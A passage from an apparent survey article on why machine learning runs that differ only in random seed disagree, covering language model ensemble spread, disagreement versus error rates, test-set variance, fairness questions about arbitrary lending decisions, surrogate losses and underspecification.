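The phases also appeared when Fehlauer and colleagues tested whether the models preferred grammatical to ungrammatical sentences. A different kind of language model, which fills in missing words, went through the last two phases, but its published versions start too late in training to check for the first two. The step size may have distorted the results, because it increases during early training, when the changes are fastest.

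The choice of seeds may also have affected the results. Van der Wal and colleagues found that seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their accuracy on standard tests differed markedly from that of the other seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of the ten pairs at that size include seed 3. As with the relu networks on Criteo, part of the measured difference may come from one run that went badly. That would make the largest models look less alike than they normally are, so it does not explain why they grew more alike than the small ones.

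### Different answers to the same questions

Differences in token probabilities matter little if the models still give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues checked this with multiple-choice questions, comparing each run's answers with those of the original seed. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

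On two sets of school science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four options and all are chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Apart from the two outliers, accuracy at each size was consistent from seed to seed. These small models get many questions wrong, which leaves plenty of room for their answers to differ.

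### What happens in larger models

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared models on 10,000 texts, leaving out the two outlier seeds. At the end of training, the divergence between 410-million-parameter runs with different seeds was about 0.1 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character. Between Pythia models of different sizes, it ranged from 0.15 to 1.7. Fine-tuning changed other models by a median of 0.40, and storing their weights in 8 bits changed them by 0.44. A new seed therefore has a smaller effect than these deliberate changes, though 0.1 is not negligible compared with the texts' own unpredictability of about 0.71 bits per byte.

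Kishino and colleagues also tracked individual runs late in training and found that the weights kept changing while the predictions barely did. The squared distance between a run's weights at two points grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them. The divergence between its predictions grew as roughly the 0.15 to 0.33 power of that number. At a power of 0.2, ten times as many steps increase the divergence by only about 60%. So in language models too, parameter distance overstates how much predictions have changed.

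The largest comparison of seeds is *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026). They measured how much the loss falls when one averages the log-probabilities of several runs, and called this gain the spread. The spread grows with the disagreement between the runs, as in the midpoint identity. The table shows four sizes from Delphi, a model family with three seeds per size. Losses are in nats per byte.

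| Parameters | Average loss | Spread | Spread as a share of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.551 | 0.023 | 11% |
| 3.4 billion | 0.492 | 0.019 | 12% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14% |

The KL divergence between two runs with similar predictions is about twice the spread. The 410-million-parameter Pythia models had a spread of 0.030, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.086 bits per byte. This is close to the 0.1 that Kishino and colleagues found with different texts and a different method.

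From the smallest to the largest Delphi model, the spread fell by almost half and the excess loss by about two thirds. So as the models grew, the runs approached the best possible predictions faster than they approached each other. The shares in the last column depend on an estimate of the lowest possible loss, but the spread does not.

In model families where models of the same size differ only in their seed, the spread shrank as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.14 and 0.20. At these rates, halving the spread takes 32 to about 150 times as many parameters. The larger Delphi models also trained on much more text, so their trend mixes the effects of size and data. But the spread also fell with size in the Pythia family, where every model trained on the same amount. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, after an early phase, extra training data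 made little difference to the spread in a series of small models that predict text one byte at a time.

They attribute the slow decline to tokens that are hard to predict. Larger models soon agree on the easy tokens, so the hard ones make up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. Fehlauer and colleagues similarly found that rare words and content words stay unstable.

Most averages still had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same total number of parameters, as Eaton and colleagues' argument would suggest. But the gap generally narrowed as models grew. If the trends continue, averaging several models will eventually beat training one larger model by the usual methods, because runs will still differ when extra size brings little further improvement.

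The average loss barely reflects these differences in predictions. Kim and colleagues found a standard deviation of only about 0.008 in the loss of 300-million-parameter models with different seeds. In the 447-million-parameter Delphi models, the divergence between two runs is about 0.3 per token in the same units, nearly 40 times as much. Standard test scores can vary more than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

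All these comparisons involve runs that were separate from the first step. Many language models instead share most of their training and diverge only at the end, and these differ much less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues copied their small models at various points and continued each copy with the remaining text in a different order. The share of the usual spread that disappeared was approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac bT\right)^{0.445},$$

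where $b/T$ is the fraction of training the copies had in common. Sharing the first tenth of training removes about 31% of the spread, and sharing the first half removes about 63%. The early steps therefore account for more than their share of the final differences, as they did in the image networks of Kwok and colleagues. But copies that separate halfway through still end up with more than a third of the spread of fully independent runs.

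## Is disagreement between equally accurate runs a problem or harmless noise?

Disagreement between equally accurate runs is mostly harmless if only the model's average quality matters. Image classifiers that differ only in their random seed usually have almost the same accuracy on new data, even when their scores on a particular test set differ. But the disagreement matters to a loan applicant whose answer depends on the seed, or to a company whose other software relies on one model's particular predictions. Researchers can measure how often predictions change, but whether the applicant has a fair complaint is partly a question of values.

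### Runs disagree about as often as they err

Two classifiers with the same error rate $e$ can disagree on anywhere from 0 to $2e$ of cases. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers and counted how often each pair labeled new images differently. They found that real networks tend to disagree on about $e$ of cases, near the middle of the possible range. The table shows their averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

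| What differs between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as they err. Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images disagree only slightly less often, though one would expect the difference to be much larger. Summers and Dinneen also found disagreement and error rates that were close, at 10.7% and about 10%. The two rates are further apart on ImageNet, where D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found 16.0% disagreement at an error rate of 24.1%.

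The finding lets developers estimate a model's error rate without labels. They can train the model twice, run both copies on unlabelled data and use the rate of disagreement as the estimate. In the experiments, the estimate reflected even small differences in error between networks of different width or depth.

The disagreement rate and the error rate match only on average across images. On many images the runs disagree more often than they err, and on many others the reverse is true. If 80% of runs label an image correctly and the other 20% all give the same wrong label, the error rate on that image is 20%, but two runs disagree on it 32% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, the error rate is 80% and the disagreement rate is still 32%. The images therefore don't divide into easy ones that all runs get right and hard ones on which all runs guess at random. If they did, the two rates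 would match on every image, because two random guesses differ from each other as often as one guess differs from the truth.

### Why the rates match

Jiang and colleagues explain the balance by calibration. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1. The runs are calibrated if, among all inputs where a fraction $q$ of all possible runs votes for class 1, a fraction $q$ belongs to class 1. For example, of the inputs where 80% of runs vote for class 1, 80% belong to class 1.

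Two independent runs disagree when one votes for class 1 and the other for class 0, which has a probability of

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

A single run makes an error when it votes for class 1 and the label is 0, or the reverse. Under calibration, each case has probability $q(1-q)$ among inputs with vote share $q$, so the expected error is also $2q(1-q)$. At a vote share of 0.8, the expected disagreement and error are both 32%. Since the two rates are equal at every vote share, they are equal over all inputs. In effect, the true label behaves like the vote of one more run. Two runs with the same error rate would disagree at twice that rate if they shared no errors, but here they disagree at only that rate, so they have half their errors in common.

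The same result holds for more than two classes. When calibration is imperfect, the gap between the two rates cannot exceed a measure of the miscalibration. For networks with different starting weights, that limit was about 10 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using the result to estimate errors is circular. To check whether runs are calibrated on new data, a developer needs labels, and could use those labels to count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version, though they suggest that developers can assume runs are calibrated on data from the training distribution.

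Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, both on its own test images and on a mixed collection that adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose in both cases, and it was worse overall on the mixed collection. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so calibration does not fully explain the pattern. They also point out that the theorem holds without retraining if one draws labels at random from a single network's calibrated probabilities.

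Higher accuracy can increase or reduce disagreement between runs, depending on how the model changes. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that it can often increase disagreement, because complex models are more sensitive to random choices in training. For example, replacing a linear model, whose runs may agree closely despite many errors, with a neural network can increase both accuracy and disagreement. Among similar neural networks, further gains in accuracy tend to reduce disagreement, as expected if disagreement follows the error rate.

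### Are lucky seeds better?

When a developer trains the same network many times, some seeds score higher than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asked whether the networks with higher scores are really better. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

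He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Picking the best seed on a test set therefore mostly selects for luck with those particular images.

The luck comes from errors on different test images, which are almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one test image correctly, and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would label both correctly, and 21.83% did.

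Jordan used this to estimate how much accuracy varies on the underlying distribution, meaning the whole source from which the test images come. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of runs gets image $i$ wrong. With independent errors, the error rate on $n$ test images would vary like the average of $n$ coin flips, with a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. If some networks are really better than others, they make fewer errors on many images at once, which adds to the variance. The excess gives an estimate of the variance in true error:

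$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{variance of test error between runs}-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

Independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points in test accuracy, and the observed value was 0.149. The excess corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in true accuracy, which is accuracy on the underlying distribution. The variance in true accuracy was 20 times smaller than the variance in test accuracy. This holds only for networks trained long enough. After 4 epochs instead of 64, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.52 points.

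### Why test scores vary anyway

Calibration also explains why scores on a fixed test set must vary. On an input with vote share $q$, a run is right or wrong like a coin flip with variance $q(1-q)$, whichever label is correct. That is half the expected error, $2q(1-q)$. The average variance per example is therefore $e/2$, and for a test set of $n$ examples Jordan proves that

$$\text{expected variance on the test set}=\frac{e}{2n}+\left(1-\frac1n\right)\times\text{variance in true error}.$$

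Even if all runs are equally good, the first term remains. At an error rate of 10%, it gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points on 10,000 test cases and 0.71 points on 1,000. Jordan checked the formula on 511 yes-or-no tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it predicted the variation almost exactly. With $k$ classes, calibration guarantees a variance of at least $e/(nk)$.

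The title of an early version of the paper called this variation "harmless and inevitable". It is inevitable only if the runs are calibrated. A procedure that always returned the same model would have vote shares of 0 or 1 on every input, so it could be calibrated across runs only if it never made an error. But this is no reason to avoid reproducibility, because one fixed model can still output well-calibrated probabilities.

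Jordan (2024) repeated the comparison in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, using a much faster training method and 10,000 runs for each of six settings. He reports at least five times less variance on the underlying distribution than on the test set. His standard deviations, 0.018 to 0.037 points against 0.116 to 0.157, imply 18 to 50 times less variance. These runs lasted at most 20 epochs, so the low variance depends on how close a network is to the point where it stops improving, not on the number of epochs. Averaging each network's predictions over shifted and mirrored copies of an image reduced the variation in test scores but worsened calibration, as the theory suggests.

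True accuracy does sometimes vary substantially between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Retraining the larger one several times and keeping the best run can therefore produce a better model. True accuracy also varied much more when the test images were a different kind from the training images.

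### What equal accuracy leaves out

Jordan's result concerns a model's overall quality, not its answer in any one case. His networks had an error rate of 5.6%, so if disagreement was close to the error rate, two of them labeled about 500 of the 10,000 test images differently. Their true accuracies typically differed by only about 0.05 percentage points, or 5 images. The choice between two such networks therefore hardly matters to a developer, but if the images were loan applications, it would change the answer for about 500 people.

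The result also does not cover software that uses the predictions. Suppose a bank has written special rules for the customers its fraud detector wrongly flags. A retrained detector with the same accuracy may flag other customers, for whom the bank has no rules. Unstable predictions also make debugging harder. If a developer edits a program, retrains it and finds that 10% of predictions have changed, most of the changes may be unrelated to the edit.

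### Do arbitrary decisions wrong anyone?

Black and colleagues ask how a lender can justify rejecting an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. The usual justification is that the lender chose the most accurate model available. When several models are equally accurate, that reason supports all of them, so it cannot explain why the lender used one that rejected this applicant.

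Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, do not think an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs the applicant. An employer who rejects people because of their race does wrong them, but the wrong lies in the discrimination rather than in the arbitrariness. An employer with a needlessly poor selection method mainly harms itself, and it has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own interests well. Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when many employers or lenders rely on the same model, because the same people may then be rejected everywhere.

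This argument is strong against the idea that everyone has a right to the best possible selection method. It is even stronger when the choice is between two equally accurate seeds, since neither serves the lender better. But it does not settle whether someone with great power over another person's life owes that person a reason. A court has such power over a defendant, who cannot choose another court the way a rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere.

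Black and colleagues reply that American credit law seems to reject arbitrary decisions even when applicants can turn to another lender. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. But Black and colleagues acknowledge that lenders have to justify their method only when it disadvantages a protected group. A lender could truthfully give low income as the reason for a refusal without mentioning that a model trained with another seed would have approved the loan. The law therefore gives their position some indirect support, but does not require lenders to justify their choice of seed.

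Black and colleagues also discuss a study of 500,000 credit files, in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at different credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale see this as a sign of arbitrary assessment. Black and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences between equally accurate models, but this assumes that the bureaus had similar information. Different records alone could produce different scores.

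### When disagreement is useful

If lenders' models make different errors, someone wrongly refused by one lender may get a loan from another. Forcing all models to agree would remove this second chance. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend choosing at random among several good models, so that the same people do not bear every error.

A developer with several equally accurate models can also choose among them for other reasons. Black and colleagues suggest preferring a model that relies on things applicants can change, so that rejected applicants can realistically qualify later. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to look for equally good models that discriminate less. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that a person who loses out under the new model has little ground for complaint,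 because nobody was entitled to the old one.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in a healthcare case study that the promised benefits of this variety did not materialise. One reason was that all the equally good models rated some qualified people as high risks, so changing the seed would not help them.

Other parts of the dispute are also empirical. Repeated training can show whether seeds differ in true accuracy on a given task, and a company can test what happens to its other systems when it replaces one model with another. But people who agree on these facts may still disagree about what to do. Suppose 70% of the acceptable models would approve an applicant. A lender could follow the majority and approve the loan, draw a model at random for each applicant, or draw one model and use it for everyone. Black and colleagues recommend majority voting for governments,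 which have a special duty to be consistent. They prefer that each private lender draw its own model, so that lenders do not all refuse the same people.

The choice depends on whether consistency or a second chance matters more. Black and colleagues also distinguish a random choice, which someone makes deliberately and can explain, from an arbitrary one, which nobody considered. By that standard, deploying whichever run finished first is arbitrary, but drawing lots among several acceptable models is not, even if the applicant has the same 70% chance either way.

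## What happens when the training loss is not the measure that matters?

Two models with the same training loss can score differently on the measure a developer cares about, because training usually minimises a stand-in for that measure. For classifiers, theory bounds the mismatch when the loss is close to the best possible value. For language models, the loss predicts test scores well when the models differ greatly in quality, but it poorly predicts which of several nearly equal runs will score higher.

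### Why training uses a stand-in

Gradient descent can't train a classifier on accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives a sick patient a 0.43 probability of being sick. A small change to one weight might raise this to 0.44, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the prediction is still wrong, so accuracy stays the same. Accuracy is a step function of the weights that changes only when a patient crosses the cut-off, so its gradient is zero or undefined and gives no direction for the next step. Integer programming, which Marx and colleagues used for linear classifiers, can count errors exactly, but it is far too slow for large networks.

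Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, such as the logarithmic loss, which falls a little whenever the probability of the true label rises. But a surrogate can rate two models as equal when their accuracy differs. Suppose two cases are both truly positive:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, case 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability, case 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average logarithmic loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |
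| Correct at a cut-off of 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Correct at a cut-off of 0.7 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The two models have the same log loss because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.9 × 0.4 both equal 0.36. Model A is more accurate at a cut-off of 0.5, and model B is more accurate at 0.7. The choice of surrogate loss also matters, since model A has the lower squared loss, at 0.16 against 0.185.

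### How far a surrogate can mislead

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when a low surrogate loss guarantees a low error rate. Excess error is the gap between a classifier's error rate and the lowest rate that any predictor could reach. For a suitable surrogate,

$$\psi(\text{excess error})\le\text{excess surrogate loss},$$

where $\psi$ depends on the surrogate, equals zero at zero and is positive for any positive excess error. Driving the excess surrogate loss to zero therefore drives the excess error to zero. A convex surrogate is suitable if, at the point midway between yes and no, it has a well-defined slope and falls as the score moves towards the true label. Squared and logarithmic loss both qualify.

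The bound for squared loss takes only a few steps. Let $p$ be the true probability of a yes and $q$ the model's prediction. If $q$ is on the wrong side of 0.5, the model picks the less likely label, which raises its expected error on that case by $2|p-0.5|$. Since 0.5 lies between $p$ and $q$, this is at most $2|q-p|$. The average of $|q-p|$ cannot exceed the square root of the average of $(q-p)^2$, which is the excess squared loss $\Delta$. So

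$$\text{excess error}\le 2\sqrt{\Delta}.$$

An excess loss of 0.01 allows up to 20 percentage points of excess error, and an excess loss of 0.0001 allows up to 2 points. For logarithmic loss, the bound is $\sqrt{2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess loss, which gives about 14 points at $\Delta = 0.01$.

A positive excess squared loss sets only an upper limit on how far a model's error rate can exceed the lowest possible rate. Suppose every case has a true probability of 0.6, model A always predicts 0.5001, and model B always predicts 0.4999. Both have an excess squared loss of about 0.01. Model A always answers yes and is wrong 40% of the time, which is the lowest possible rate. Model B always answers no and is wrong 60% of the time, which reaches the upper limit.

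The guarantee is stronger when few cases have true probabilities near 0.5. If every true probability is at least $m$ away from 0.5, the excess error is at most $2\Delta/m$. With $m=0.3$ and an excess loss of 0.01, this bound is about 7 percentage points instead of 20. Bartlett and colleagues prove similar improvements under more general conditions on how many cases lie near 0.5.

Their basic theorem compares a model with the best of all possible predictors, but developers search a limited class of models, and the model in that class with the lowest surrogate loss may not make the fewest errors. Suppose four patients have test results of 0, 0, 1 and 10, and the last two have the disease. The straight line with the lowest squared loss is about $0.29+0.078x$. It misses the disease in the third patient, whose score of 0.36 is below the cut-off. The line $x$ labels all four patients correctly,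 but its squared loss is much higher because it predicts 10 for the last patient, whose label is 1.

*H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) addresses this limitation by proving bounds for a given class of models. The bounds include a correction for the gap between the best single model in the class and what the class could achieve if it could use a different model for each case. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) shows that the square root in the bound is unavoidable for smooth surrogates without further assumptions about the data.

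The hinge loss, a surrogate with a kink, has a better guarantee, since the excess error is at most the excess hinge loss. But in the theorems of Ahn and colleagues, kinks also allow tiny errors to drive two runs apart. A surrogate that follows accuracy more closely can therefore make the parameters less reproducible.

### Do surrogates explain why runs disagree?

Ahn and colleagues name surrogate losses as one reason runs with nearly the same loss can give very different predictions. Surrogate losses explain why such runs can differ in accuracy, but accuracy can differ widely even when the predicted probabilities barely do. The models that predict 0.5001 and 0.4999 differ by 20 points in accuracy. A gap in the true measure, here accuracy, is therefore weak evidence of a large gap in the predicted probabilities.

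Predictions also differ when the loss is close to the measure of interest. Advertising systems need accurate click probabilities, and logarithmic loss rewards them, yet the predictions of Google's click models differed by more than 10%. Kim and colleagues judged their language models by the loss itself, and the gain from averaging models trained with different seeds shows that those models' predictions differed too. Training on the measure of interest would not solve the problem, because classifiers with equal error rates can give different predictions in many cases.

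Trained models can differ in ways that do not affect the training loss. The loss cannot penalise these differences, so they may depend on the random seed. If they affect the measure that matters, its value will vary from run to run.

### Equal loss in language models

A language model's training loss is its average logarithmic loss on the next token, but users want correct answers and working programs. Most tokens have little to do with either. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether an answer is right, and the probability the model gives those tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.29. The loss on them rises by about 1, but the average loss rises by only about 0.0001.

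In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with equal pretraining loss are equally useful for downstream tasks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text, and downstream tasks are those that developers later use the model for. They generated artificial text from known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in hidden tokens until the models' loss was close to that minimum. For the downstream tasks, they fitted a simple linear classifier to each model's internal outputs to identify grammatical categories.

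| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm downstream results | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same architecture and 235 million parameters. The third is an imaginary model whose internal outputs are the correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst downstream accuracy. Larger models were also 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

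Near the lowest possible loss, all models must make nearly the same predictions, so the differences that Liu and colleagues found come from how the models compute those predictions. A model's parameters therefore matter when a developer trains it further, which is an exception to the rule that only predictions matter.

The small network $a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(bz)$ shows why. The settings $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(0.01, 100)$ give the same output for every input. Suppose fine-tuning begins with an example where $z=1$ and the correct output is 1.1. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size 0.01, moves the first network's output from 1 to 1.002. The same step moves the second network's output from 1 to 11, because the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$.

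Liu and colleagues link downstream accuracy to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. By their measure, the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the deliberately harmed model as around the ordinary one. They prove that stochastic gradient descent, once it has reached the lowest loss, moves towards flatter solutions, which may be why longer training helped. But the evidence that flatness itself improves downstream accuracy is mostly correlational, apart from a proof for a very simple artificial language.

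### Loss across model sizes

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly on 12 tests in English and Chinese. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, models of all three sizes fell on the same curve, as did 28 smaller models trained on different amounts of text. On four of the harder tests, including school mathematics problems and the MMLU exam, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

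Du and colleagues give two reasons why their result differs from that of Liu and colleagues. The first is that large language models are far from the lowest possible loss, so differences between models that reach it may not matter yet. The second is that Du and colleagues tested models by prompting, without further training, so a model's score depended only on its predictions.

The correlations between loss and score are strong but leave some room for scores to differ at equal loss. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation was −0.994, so the scatter around a straight line is about 11% of the spread in scores. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across the models, the typical deviation from the line would be 1.6 points. That is small compared with the difference between a weak model and a strong one, but similar to the gains that developers often report for a new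 method.

The curve also depends on the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They found that the loss on downstream tasks followed the loss on general text according to

$$L_{\text{task}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{task}},$$

where the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses attainable with the given training data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, optimiser settings or even its basic architecture had little effect, and different seeds lay on the same curve.

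However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which is smoother than accuracy. One of their models never beat chance on a set of science questions, yet its loss on them followed the curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same relationship between loss and ability, but also cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of downstream tasks improve predictably with scale.

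Fine-tuning weakens the relationship even when the data stay the same. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned each version on six reasoning tasks. The standard strength, 0.1, gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609. Strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but noticeably better results after fine-tuning. Overall, lower loss still tended to go with better results. The experiments stopped at 4 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues caution that a much lower loss may matter more in very large models trained for longer. Their results still extend Liu and colleagues' main point to real text and to models that are not close to the lowest possible loss.

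### Choosing between nearly equal runs

A curve that predicts test scores well from loss across model sizes may be of little use for choosing between seeds. Suppose a test score rises by 30 points as the loss falls by 0.6. The standard deviation in loss of 0.008 that Kim and colleagues found between seeds would then correspond to only 0.4 points. If scores vary between seeds by more than that for other reasons, the run with the lowest loss will often not have the highest score.

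*Physics of Language Models* compares eight 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with different random seeds, each on 100 billion tokens. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, but the loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. Substantial variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. A 2-point advantage for a new architecture at this scale may therefore be due to the seed.

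Luck with particular questions accounts for some of this, as it did for Jordan's image classifiers. If a model's errors on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score on $n$ questions is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$. LAMBADA has about 5,000 passages, so the limit is 0.7 points, and the best and worst of eight runs would typically be no more than about 2 points apart. A 4-point gap suggests that some runs really were better at the task.

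Accuracy varies more by chance on smaller tests. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with five seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 3.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect. The usual evaluation set for COPA has only 100 questions, so chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points. They also checked the popular belief that 42 is a lucky seed and found that no seed was consistently best.

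Larger models can also vary a lot. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic. This range of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or the training method. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, so the seed affected the score but not the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The scores do not show how close the runs' losses were, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

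Part of the drop came from the form of the answers. In the weakest run, 41% of responses lacked the final answer line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. A test score is also a stand-in for usefulness, and it can be wrong. An early version of the scoring program took the last option mentioned in a response as its answer, so it marked down models that gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. This produced a false difference of almost 30 points on one set of questions.

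Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many runs a reliable comparison needs. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, detecting a true difference of $d$ with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

$$n=2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. With their estimate of 4.4 points for $\sigma$, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs of each version, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither.

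Averaging over many tasks can reduce the number of runs needed, because a seed that does badly on one task may do well on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a language model on artificial bracket sequences before its usual pretraining improves it. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average score over many tasks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the bracket training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. With so little variation, the formula gives less than one run of each version for a gain of this size. But on a separate grammar test the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either a benefit or a harm.

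## What happens when test data differ from training data?

Two models that score equally well on held-out data can perform very differently once the data change. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they barely test a model on inputs that the source rarely or never produces. Ahn and colleagues give this as another reason to look beyond the loss. On many image tests, accuracy on changed data closely tracks accuracy on held-out data across hundreds of models. But runs that differ only in their random seed sometimes vary more than ten times as much on changed data as on held-out data.

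### Equally good models that rely on different things

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) consider the set $\mathcal F^*$ of all predictors that a training pipeline could return and that have nearly the lowest loss on the training distribution. They call the pipeline underspecified if this set contains many predictors. Held-out scores on the training distribution can't distinguish these predictors, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one the developer gets. The set resembles a Rashomon set, but D'Amour and colleagues mainly study how its members behave on data from other distributions.

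Suppose every bird in the training photographs is in a natural landscape and every car is in a city. A model that recognises shapes and a model that recognises backgrounds both label every training photograph correctly. They disagree on a photograph of a bird in a street, and nothing in the training data favours one model over the other.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict between training and use. Suppose the photographs are so blurry that shapes identify the object 90% of the time and backgrounds 95% of the time. The background model now has the better held-out score, so most runs will learn to use backgrounds and fail on the bird in the street. One real skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were informative in the training images, but they would be missing if the classifier examined patients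 before a doctor did.

In a structural conflict, a developer who chooses a model that ignores the misleading feature has to accept a worse held-out score. In an underspecified task, $\mathcal F^*$ may already contain a model that behaves well on the new data, and the developer can choose it without losing performance on familiar data.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) propose a formal measure based on the largest group of models that all have low training and validation loss but give different answers on nearly all shifted inputs. The measure is the share of all possible models that belong to this group. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for yes-or-no labels. If model A contradicts B everywhere and B contradicts C everywhere, A and C always agree, so the group can't contain three different models. Their practical conclusion, which doesn't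 depend on the measure, is that without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data cannot show which model will do best on shifted data.

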